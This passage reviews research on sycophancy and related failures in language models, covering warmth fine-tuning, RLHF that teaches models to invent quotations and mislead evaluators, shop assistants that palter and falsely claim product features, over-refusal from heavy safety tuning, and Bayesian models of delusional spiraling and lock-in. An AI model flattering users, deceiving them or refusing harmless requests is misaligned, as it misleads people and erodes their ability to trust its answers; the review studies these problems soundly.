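The researchers also added sentences such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" or "I think the answer is London" to the questions. The table gives the average gap between the warm and original models, estimated with a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tests.

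| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user stated no belief, so sycophancy accounts for only about 4 points of the 11-point gap when the user stated a false belief.

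The paper's abstract reports a much larger overall effect, with error rates 10 to 30 points higher. The averages never get close to 30 because they pool very different results. Five models, four tests and 18 versions of each question give 360 comparisons between a warm model and its original. The range presumably describes the larger gaps among them, although the paper doesn't specify which ones. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write "up to 30% less accurate" in their press release, which makes clear that 30 is a maximum. But 10 is not a minimum, since the average increase on plain questions was below 10 points on every test. For most purposes, the best summary is an increase of about 7 points on a plain question and about 12 when the user is sad.

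### Was warmth the cause?

Almost any further training can damage a model, so the researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. That test used openly harmful requests, so a persistent user might still find a warm model easier to persuade.

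Answer length explains very little of the gap in errors between the warm and original models. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and shorter answers were slightly more often wrong, by 0.32 points per 100 characters. The difference in length therefore accounts for about half a point, and a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for it.

As the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same conversations but with answers rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. This is strong evidence that the conversations themselves didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. It is weaker evidence about the effect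 of warmth alone, because the cold answers were also more direct, which might improve accuracy. The researchers also had to use a lower learning rate (smaller updates to the model) for GPT-4o's cold training because the training was unstable.

The original models also lost accuracy when they were only instructed to be warm, not trained to be, though the losses were smaller and less consistent. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in the larger Llama.

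Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that a control is missing: models trained on the same conversations with ChatGPT's original answers, which had not been made warmer or colder. They ran this control on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests similar to those Ibrahim and colleagues used.

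| Model | Misconceptions, original answers | Misconceptions, warm answers | Trivia, original answers | Trivia, warm answers | Medicine, original answers | Medicine, warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

Training on the original answers lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than warmth. This seems right for small models, and it fits the loss of general knowledge in Ibrahim and colleagues' smallest Llama, which they did not also train on cold answers as a control.

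The result casts much less doubt on the findings for larger models. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and the larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold answers showed little or no damage. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the losses in free text, and their warm models mostly kept their scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could hardly detect any harm, because the original Llama resisted the user's view only 3.7% of the time. Training large models on unrewritten answers and testing them in free text, with users who are sad or mistaken, would settle the question.

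Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that training models to be warm can make them less honest. They built a smaller dataset whose questions resembled the tests, and had GPT-4o answer them either always warmly or in a tone suited to the topic (direct for maths, firm when a user was wrong, warm for emotional support). Training on either version left most factual scores nearly unchanged. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm version lowered the three models' honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the varied tone, two models lost 8 and 6 points and one gained 20. The test has only 125 questions and its scores varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

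### Other ways to make a model warm

Two features of Ibrahim and colleagues' method limit how far the result applies to commercial chatbots. They used only SFT, while developers also use preference optimisation. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the training answers, under instructions to be far warmer than most assistants, and checked a sample of only 50 rewritten messages. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction while making an answer warmer, the models would have learned to soften corrections, which is a more specific lesson than warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that few real messages may combine a factual question with an emotional disclosure. They add that their training conversations were less intimate than those on companion apps, so the real problem could be worse.

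Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, though the evidence so far shows a smaller one. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that trained a small Llama model on a judge's scores, supportiveness had the largest effect of the 20 values tested. Claude wrote the scoring instructions, which didn't mention sycophancy but rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised challenges to the user. A model trained on them agreed inappropriately about 6 points more often than one trained on the opposite instructions. Across all 20 values, the average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points at the end of training, when it was still growing. A model trained with a neutral judge fell between those trained to favour a value and those trained on the opposite, so emphasising a value added only about 2 points to the effect of ordinary training.

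These results show that training a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy, but not that a warm model has to be inaccurate. *FIGS* (2026) describes a system prompt that instructs the model to be warm in proportion to the situation and to hold its position under pressure. The table shows how often four recent models gave sycophantic answers with and without this prompt.

| Model | No special prompt | Warm but firm prompt |
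|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

A prompt for a neutral, factual tone reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points. But with that prompt, the models failed to acknowledge emotions appropriately in 8% to 42% of cases, compared with at most 2% under the warm but firm prompt. These results come from prompting, and a model trained on warm, firm answers might behave differently. Still, they suggest that the Oxford experiment's instructions to be reassuring, with no guidance on disagreeing, were a particularly risky way to ask for warmth.

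### Training for approval

If raters can't tell which answers are right, preference optimisation could reward a model for becoming more convincing instead of more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test this systematically with human evaluators.

Researchers gave a small Llama 2 model questions about long stories, each with two possible answers, and had it choose one and argue for it. They compared the model after SFT with the same model after RLHF. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with access to the story. In a parallel experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge computer programs written by another small model.

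| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the share of their answers that people approved of by 6 to 14 percentage points. Evaluators spent as long or slightly longer on answers written after RLHF, so the higher approval wasn't due to them spending less time checking. On the story questions, the model had learned to invent quotations or quote selectively, and to argue consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, and some incorrect ones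 passed every test the evaluators wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code for the story experiment. The reward model never received the story, so it couldn't tell which answer was right. The language model received only the beginning, because the code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, about 87% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore hardly reward answers for being correct, though it could still reward them for being persuasive.

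When critics of the study by Wen and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people, so they haven't shown that the improved model would mislead people less. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either.

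The human results still show that training makes wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't depend on the truth, which is a narrower finding than the title suggests. In Wen and colleagues' own comparison, a model rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less, which supports this reading. How often that condition holds in commercial training is a separate question. It is unlikely to hold for a maths problem with an automatic check, but a rater with a few minutes to judge a medical answer and no medical knowledge may be in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the story.

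### Indifference to truth

A model trained for approval may still represent the truth internally but stop reporting it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study this possibility in *Machine Bullshit*, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. This differs from lying because a liar pays attention to the truth in order to avoid it.

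Their Bullshit Index compares what a model "believes" with what it claims. To measure belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability $p$ that it gives to a statement being true. The claim $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}|, \qquad r_{pb} = \frac{\mu_{1} - \mu_{0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

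Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in statements the model claims are true, $\mu_0$ is the average belief in those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. Because $r_{pb}$ is a correlation, it lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose an AI sales assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to two statements about a television and 0.1 to two others. If it tells the customer that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 1 and the index is 0. If it also calls one of the unlikely statements true, the index is 0.42. If it calls only one likely and one unlikely statement true, the index is 1. A model that claimed the opposite of everything it believed would also have an index of 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs. A low index therefore doesn't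 guarantee honesty, so Liang and colleagues use the sign of the correlation to distinguish sincerity from lying.

In the experiment, small Llama models acted as assistants in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The assistant sees a table that lists the feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. The figures below show how often one of the models, Llama 3 8B, claimed that this product had the feature.

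| What the table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures determine how much a customer can learn from the assistant. Before training, it was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. A customer who knew these rates and initially thought the two cases equally likely should be 88% confident after hearing the claim from the earlier model, but only 59% confident after hearing it from the later one. A customer who didn't know that training had changed the model would trust the later model's claim far too much.

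The index rose by 0.285. The models' measured beliefs changed much less than their claims, which suggests that they still had the correct information. The models also used four kinds of misleading language more often: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest", claims without evidence, and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. An assistant palters if it praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risks. Paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points in the shop, but by only 7.9 on a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios. The figures for these four categories are less reliable than those for false claims, because human raters hardly agreed on which answers belonged in each category.

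Paltering also harmed purchases the most. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one. With the other three kinds of language held constant, paltering lowered this score by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. Vague qualifiers no longer did measurable harm after training.

The models in this experiment came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger Llama model gave the "human feedback" instead of a person. It played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. It gave this feedback right after the conversation, before finding out whether the product had the feature. As training went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied, but their purchases got worse.

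The same paper tests a remedy in which the simulated customer learns how the purchase turned out before giving feedback. With this change, training improved both satisfaction and purchases, and the model admitted when no product met the requirement. Tests of the resulting models with real people also found better purchases and higher satisfaction. The reinforcement learning was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the rater knew. This is a cleaner result than Wen and colleagues', but the shop is an extreme case because almost everything the customer wants to know is hidden and the assistant gains by sounding positive. In commercial preference data, raters can check at least part of the answer to many requests.

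### Training for harmlessness

Developers usually collect preferences for harmlessness alongside preferences for helpfulness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) studied the combined effect of training on both. They trained three Pythia models and a Llama model, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF. They tested each model before this training, after SFT on the preferred answers, and after either DPO or PPO.

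SFT increased toxic language slightly and preference optimisation brought it back down, so the overall level barely changed. This is probably because SFT trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, 5.7% of which scored as highly toxic, while preference optimisation trained them to favour those answers over the rejected ones, 8.6% of which did. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions fell by 25% relative to the starting models, mostly during SFT.

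The results on bias and ethics look contradictory. After training, the models agreed with more than 80% of stereotyped statements about social groups, up from less than 40%, but the share of immoral actions they failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 39%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had become sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user said.

A model that had merely become more inclined to say "yes" could have produced both results. It would look more prejudiced on the bias test, where "yes" always meant agreeing with a stereotype. It would also look more ethical on the ethics test, where every action was wrong and the question was whether it went against human morality, so "yes" was always the right answer. Neither test included the pairs of opposite questions that researchers use to study moral advice, which would show whether the model was simply saying "yes" more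 often. The findings on toxicity and misconceptions don't have this problem.

Safety training can also make a model refuse safe questions. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added different numbers of safety examples to an ordinary instruction dataset. A few hundred, about 3% of the data, made a Llama model much safer without a significant loss of ability. With too many, the model learned to react partly to the wording of a request instead of its meaning, and began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. These refusals are clearly an effect of training, since the researchers varied the number of safety examples.

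Emotional wording can have a similar effect. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to medical questions, the ordinary Llama 3.1 model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed users to crisis services instead of answering. After fine-tuning on questions that resembled the tests, the drop was only about 4 percentage points, whether the training answers were uniformly warm or varied in tone.

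### What a refusal, a warning and a partial answer tell the user

A needless refusal withholds an answer and makes other refusals less informative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions about household chemicals are dangerous to answer, and a model refuses 90 of those and 270 of the 900 harmless ones. A user who gets a refusal can infer only a 25% chance that the question was dangerous to answer. If the model refused just 45 of the harmless questions, the chance would be 67%. Most users don't know these rates, so some will see danger where there is none, and others will learn to ignore refusals.

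OpenAI designed safe-completion training to move models away from choosing between refusing and complying. A model trained to make that choice has to guess what the user intends, which is hard when a student and an attacker might ask the same question about biology or computer security. Safe-completion training instead scores an answer's safety and helpfulness and multiplies the two scores. Yuan and colleagues report that it made answers considerably more helpful and also safer, especially on such questions, and that the remaining failures were less severe. They found this both in the comparison of o3 with GPT-5 and in the controlled pair of models. They did not measure what users learned from the answers.

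When someone asks a question such as which cleaning products they should never mix, and why, the possible responses differ a good deal in what they tell the user.

| Response | Example | What the user learns | What the user may get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Something about the request triggered a rule | Whether the danger lies in the products, the wording or the user's apparent intent |
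| Warning | "Mixing cleaning products can be dangerous." | There is a risk | Which products are dangerous, and how serious the risk is |
| Partial answer | "Never mix bleach with ammonia or acids, because this releases toxic gas." | The main facts needed to stay safe | Whether the list is complete |

A warning is informative only if the model uses it selectively. If a model ends every medical answer with advice to see a doctor, the advice doesn't help the user tell an urgent problem from a trivial one. The bare warning in the table has the same weakness because it would be equally true of almost any combination of products.

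A partial answer is usually the most useful of the three, but it can mislead if the model doesn't mention that it has left something out. Someone who reads about bleach, ammonia and acids may assume that every other combination is safe. This resembles paltering, in which true statements create a false impression, although the model may have had a good reason for the omission. Adding "there are other dangerous combinations, so check the labels" would fix the problem without revealing anything harmful. Whether safe-completion training encourages such a sentence depends on how the sentence affects the helpfulness score. A grader who sees only the answer may not notice the omission, and would then have no reason to reward the model for admitting it.

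## Formal models of what a user learns from an agreeable or uniform source

What a user can learn from an answer depends on how the chatbot would have answered if the facts were different. Bayes' rule makes this precise, and it is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds that a claim is true after seeing evidence equal the odds before, times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that garlic oil cures ear infections (odds of 1 to 4), and a chatbot endorses it. If the chatbot endorses 90% of remedies that work and 30% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 3, and her odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the chatbot instead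 endorses whatever the user seems to like, the ratio is 1 and her odds should not change. If she mistakes the second kind of chatbot for the first, she will become more confident in the remedy without having learned anything about whether it works.

### Evidence that comes from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model someone who keeps making this mistake. After seeing data $d_0$, a user gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. She picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, at random in proportion to these probabilities and tells it to the chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores $h^*$ and shows her a real-world example, so over many rounds she settles on the hypothesis that best predicts real examples. A sycophantic chatbot shows her an example $d_1$ drawn from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the distribution of examples she would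 see if $h^*$ were true. She takes $d_1$ for a real-world example and updates by Bayes' rule.

Her average belief afterwards, over all the guesses she might have stated and all the examples she might have seen, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = \sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \;\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

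The fraction is her new belief after seeing $d_1$, and the last sum is the chance that she sees it. That sum equals the denominator of the fraction, so the two cancel. This leaves $p(h \mid d_0)$ times the sum of $p(d_1 \mid h)$ over all examples, and that sum is 1. Each kind of example appears exactly as often as she already expected, so on average seeing one doesn't change her belief.

Suppose she gives hypothesis A a 70% probability and hypothesis B 30%. One kind of example has a 60% chance of appearing if A is true and 40% if B is true, and the other kind has the reverse. With the sycophantic chatbot, she sees the example that favours A with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and her belief in A rises to about 78%. If she sees the other example, it falls to about 61%. Her average belief in A stays at 70%, whichever hypothesis is true. With an impartial chatbot, the average would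 rise to 71% if A were true and fall to just under 68% if B were true. These changes are small, but over many examples they would move her belief toward the truth.

The average belief across users stays the same, but each user's belief drifts towards certainty because she keeps seeing examples that fit her own guesses. Of 100 users who start out 70% confident in A, about 70 end up nearly sure of A and about 30 nearly sure of B, regardless of which is true.

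The result depends on users stating each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. A user who always states the hypothesis she thinks most likely would do worse. In the example, she would see evidence for A 60% of the time, and her average belief in A would rise to 71% even if B were true.

### The number-sequence experiment

To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which players try to work out the hidden rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule in this version was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot (GPT-5.1 with one of five system prompts) showed them another sequence, so they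 saw only two new sequences before their final guess.

| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but break the participant's guess (2-8-14 for "increases by 2") | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about sequences, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
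| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the guess (8-10-12 for "increases by 2") | 8.4% |
| Default | No instructions beyond running the game | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sequences. Most people in the random group never found the rule, but they learned that their guess was probably wrong.

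The 23.6-point gap between the default chatbot and random sequences is far too large to be chance, although that comparison was exploratory. The planned comparisons of discovery rates gave weaker evidence. The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one, but the difference was barely significant, and the difference between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was not significant. The effects on confidence were much clearer. The agreeable chatbot did no worse than the default one, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more here than a flattering tone.

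More participants dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the same share of the random group also gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would be about 25%, still roughly four times the default chatbot's. Dropout therefore makes the size of the effect uncertain but can't account for all of it.

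The experiment had no base-model condition, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning is responsible. Batista and Griffiths mention two possible causes, training on human feedback and the tendency of any text predictor to continue a pattern. Given 2-4-6 and a guess of "increases by 2", a base model might well produce 8-10-12 too. Participants also got every new sequence from the chatbot, whereas players of Wason's original game proposed their own.

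### A conversation, round by round

The sequences in that game were all genuine examples of the rule. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a chatbot that can also make things up. They wanted to explain reports of users who became certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations. In their running example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

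1. The user says that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety if vaccines are safe, and a 2/5 chance if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and gives whatever report best supports the opinion she just stated, true or false. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
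4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

A report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds that they are by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and a report that they are safe divides the odds by 1.5. Opposite reports cancel, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If she starts at even odds, 11 more reports of danger than of safety bring her to about 86 to 1, or 98.9%, and 12 more bring her to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds.

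The simulations covered 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy ($\pi$). With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened (the calculated chance is below 0.8%). They were significantly more common even at $\pi$ = 0.1, and at $\pi$ = 1 they happened in half of the conversations. A fully sycophantic chatbot's replies carry no information about vaccines, so the view the user becomes convinced of depends on which opinions she happens to voice early on. A control chatbot that made up reports at random, without regard to her opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level of $\pi$ above zero, so made-up reports alone don't account for the effect.

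A user who is already almost certain that vaccines are dangerous will nearly always voice that opinion. Impartial reports support her 40% of the time and sycophantic ones always do, so if a fraction $\pi$ of reports are sycophantic, the share that support her is 0.4 + 0.6$\pi$. Once $\pi$ passes about 17%, most of the reports she gets support the false belief, and further conversation tends to entrench it. Below that level, she will probably recover if she keeps talking. Chandra and colleagues' measure counts both cases because it records only whether she ever reached 99% confidence.

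### True facts only, and a user who knows

In a second set of simulations, the sycophantic chatbot could not make things up. It could still choose which of the two pieces of evidence to report, but had to report it truthfully. Spirals were less common than before, but they still became more frequent as $\pi$ increased, and the increase was significant from $\pi$ = 0.1 upward.

A sycophantic chatbot restricted to true facts can still mislead, because with two facts to choose from it can usually find one that suits the user. If vaccines are safe, the chance that both facts point to safety is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chatbot can give a user who thinks they are dangerous a true but misleading fact 64% of the time. For a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood, the share of supporting reports is 0.4 + 0.24$\pi$, which exceeds one half only when $\pi$, the rate of sycophantic responses, is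 above about 42%. The restriction helps a lot, but it may not help enough, because Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models respond sycophantically 50% to 70% of the time. With more facts to choose from, the chatbot would find a suitable one even more often.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows how the chatbot works except for the value of $\pi$, which she estimates from its replies. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with her, she infers that $\pi$ is high and gives its reports less weight. Spirals were much rarer for her than for the naive user, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became rarer again from 0.6 upwards, because a chatbot that sycophantic is easy to recognise.

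Oddly, combining the remedies increased the risk for informed users, who were more likely to spiral with a sycophantic chatbot that stuck to true facts than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that choosing which true facts to present leaves fewer signs of sycophancy for the user to detect.

The risk to the informed user has a mathematical limit. If she starts at even odds and models her source correctly, misleading evidence can push her to 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The risk can be higher at particular levels, but not at most of them. The large effects in these simulations therefore come from the naive user, who calculates correctly but is wrong about what she is talking to. Chandra and colleagues would reply that small risks matter when there are many users. They quote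 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

### Other sources

The most doubtful assumption is that the user hears from nobody else. Suppose that between replies she also gets independent reports, each as informative as the chatbot's evidence and honestly chosen. On average, five such reports move her one step of 1.5 towards the truth, because three point towards it and two point away. Take a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood and a chatbot with $\pi$ = 0.6. If the chatbot can make things up, she needs almost three independent reports per reply to avoid growing more confident in the falsehood. If it can only report true facts, she needs one report for every two replies.

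Stronger evidence works faster. If a doctor is 20 times as likely to call a safe vaccine safe as to call a dangerous one safe, one such statement cancels about seven of the chatbot's replies. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* with a different model. In it, belief changes continuously, and the feedback depends on how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much she enjoys flattery. When the feedback exceeds a threshold, her belief settles into one of two entrenched states. Strong, genuine evidence can still dislodge it, though this is harder if the chatbot selects the evidence. Neither model uses data on how often real users consult anyone else, which matters most here.

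Users can also look things up, but they may do so selectively. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that such selective checking can itself make sycophancy benefit the company behind a chatbot. In the paper's model, the company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as advertised. An honest estimate combines the user's existing belief with the chatbot's findings, and a less reliable chatbot should give its findings less weight. If the user expects the answer to be 100 and the findings point to 110, a very reliable chatbot might answer 108 and a less reliable one 105. The less reliable chatbot can therefore look more reliable by exaggerating, for instance by answering 107.

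Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check all answers equally often, even if they check every one, the company's best policy is to exaggerate. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers, because users are less likely to check an answer close to what they already believe. This happens without any reward for agreement. The paper has no data on whether users check this way or whether companies respond to it, so it offers a possible cause of sycophancy alongside the raters' preferences. It also suggests that checking only surprising answers protects users less than they might think.

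### Do users take agreement at face value?

The results for the naive user assume that people don't adjust for flattery at all. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) question this assumption in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In their experiment with 1,500 people, a measurably sycophantic chatbot still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. They explain this result with a simple model in which users expect some sycophancy and correct for it. The amount of sycophancy then makes no difference, unless the user is naive or the chatbot flatters more than she is used to.

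This result is compatible with Chandra and colleagues' finding that an informed user can still go wrong, because the two models describe different kinds of sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot rates business plans out of 10 and always adds two points. A user who knows this can subtract two and recover the honest rating. If the chatbot instead gives every plan a 9, a user who knows this can ignore the rating, but she can't learn from it how good her plan is. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot is closer to the second kind, and its user also has to work out how often it behaves that way. Real chatbots probably do some of both.

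It is also unclear whether people update as Bayes' rule requires. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 experiment with 377 people, participants' beliefs moved towards an AI's recommendation on average, but hardly moved when the recommendation agreed with a belief that was already strong. Bayes' rule also predicts this small change, since a belief of 95% has little room to rise, so the result is not clear evidence against spirals.

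The models also treat each reply as independent evidence. If 12 replies all rest on the same study, a careful reasoner should multiply her odds by 1.5 once, not 12 times. A user who notices the repetition is therefore less likely to spiral than the simulated user. But if she finds a claim more convincing each time she hears it, she could spiral even if every reply were honest. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined the feedback loop by fitting statistical models to real chat logs. The models fit better when they allowed the user's and chatbot's messages to influence each other than when only the user's could influence the chatbot's.

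### When models learn from their users

In the formal models discussed so far, the chatbot stays the same while the user changes. But developers keep training chatbots on text and preferences from people, many of whom now use chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population.

In this model, everyone is trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user combines her own noisy measurements with what the AI reports, and the AI combines the users' beliefs to form its own estimate. Users mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, even though its reports partly reflect their own beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence again, the AI learns from their updated beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

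Let $N$ be the number of users plus the one AI, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated precision at face value. Each time evidence travels from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is 0.9, the repeated evidence loses weight with each round trip, and new measurements eventually outweigh it. If it is 1.1, the weight grows exponentially, and random errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything that comes later. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if and only if this factor is at most 1. Above 1, the population becomes more and more confident in the wrong answer.

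They call this condition weak because with 100 users the weights need to be only just over 0.1, but whether it is weak depends on how the AI combines opinions. If it treats 100 users who all heard the same thing from a chatbot as 100 independent sources, the condition is easy to meet. If it scales its weights down so that all the users together count as much as one ($\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1)$), the number is just $\lambda_2$, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The model also assumes that the AI gets information only through its users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that AI models acquire independently of people, work against lock-in. For example, a language model that learns mathematics from automatically checked answers has a source of information that its users can't contaminate.

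They offer two kinds of evidence. The first is a simulation in which 100 copies of a small GPT model played users with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. These simulated users consulted an "authority", another copy that had access to all their opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. This illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the simulated users how much to trust the authority, and agents that run on the same model may converge for that reason alone.

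The other evidence comes from real conversations in WildChat. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also looked for sudden changes of trend when a new version of a model replaced an old one, and on their main measure the trend turned downwards all three times. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

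The evidence comes from only three dates, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure also reflects belief only indirectly. People might raise fewer moral topics after an update because the new version is better at coding, without having changed their minds. In theory, lock-in can happen under certain conditions, but the data don't yet show that it has begun.

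### When everyone uses the same narrow source

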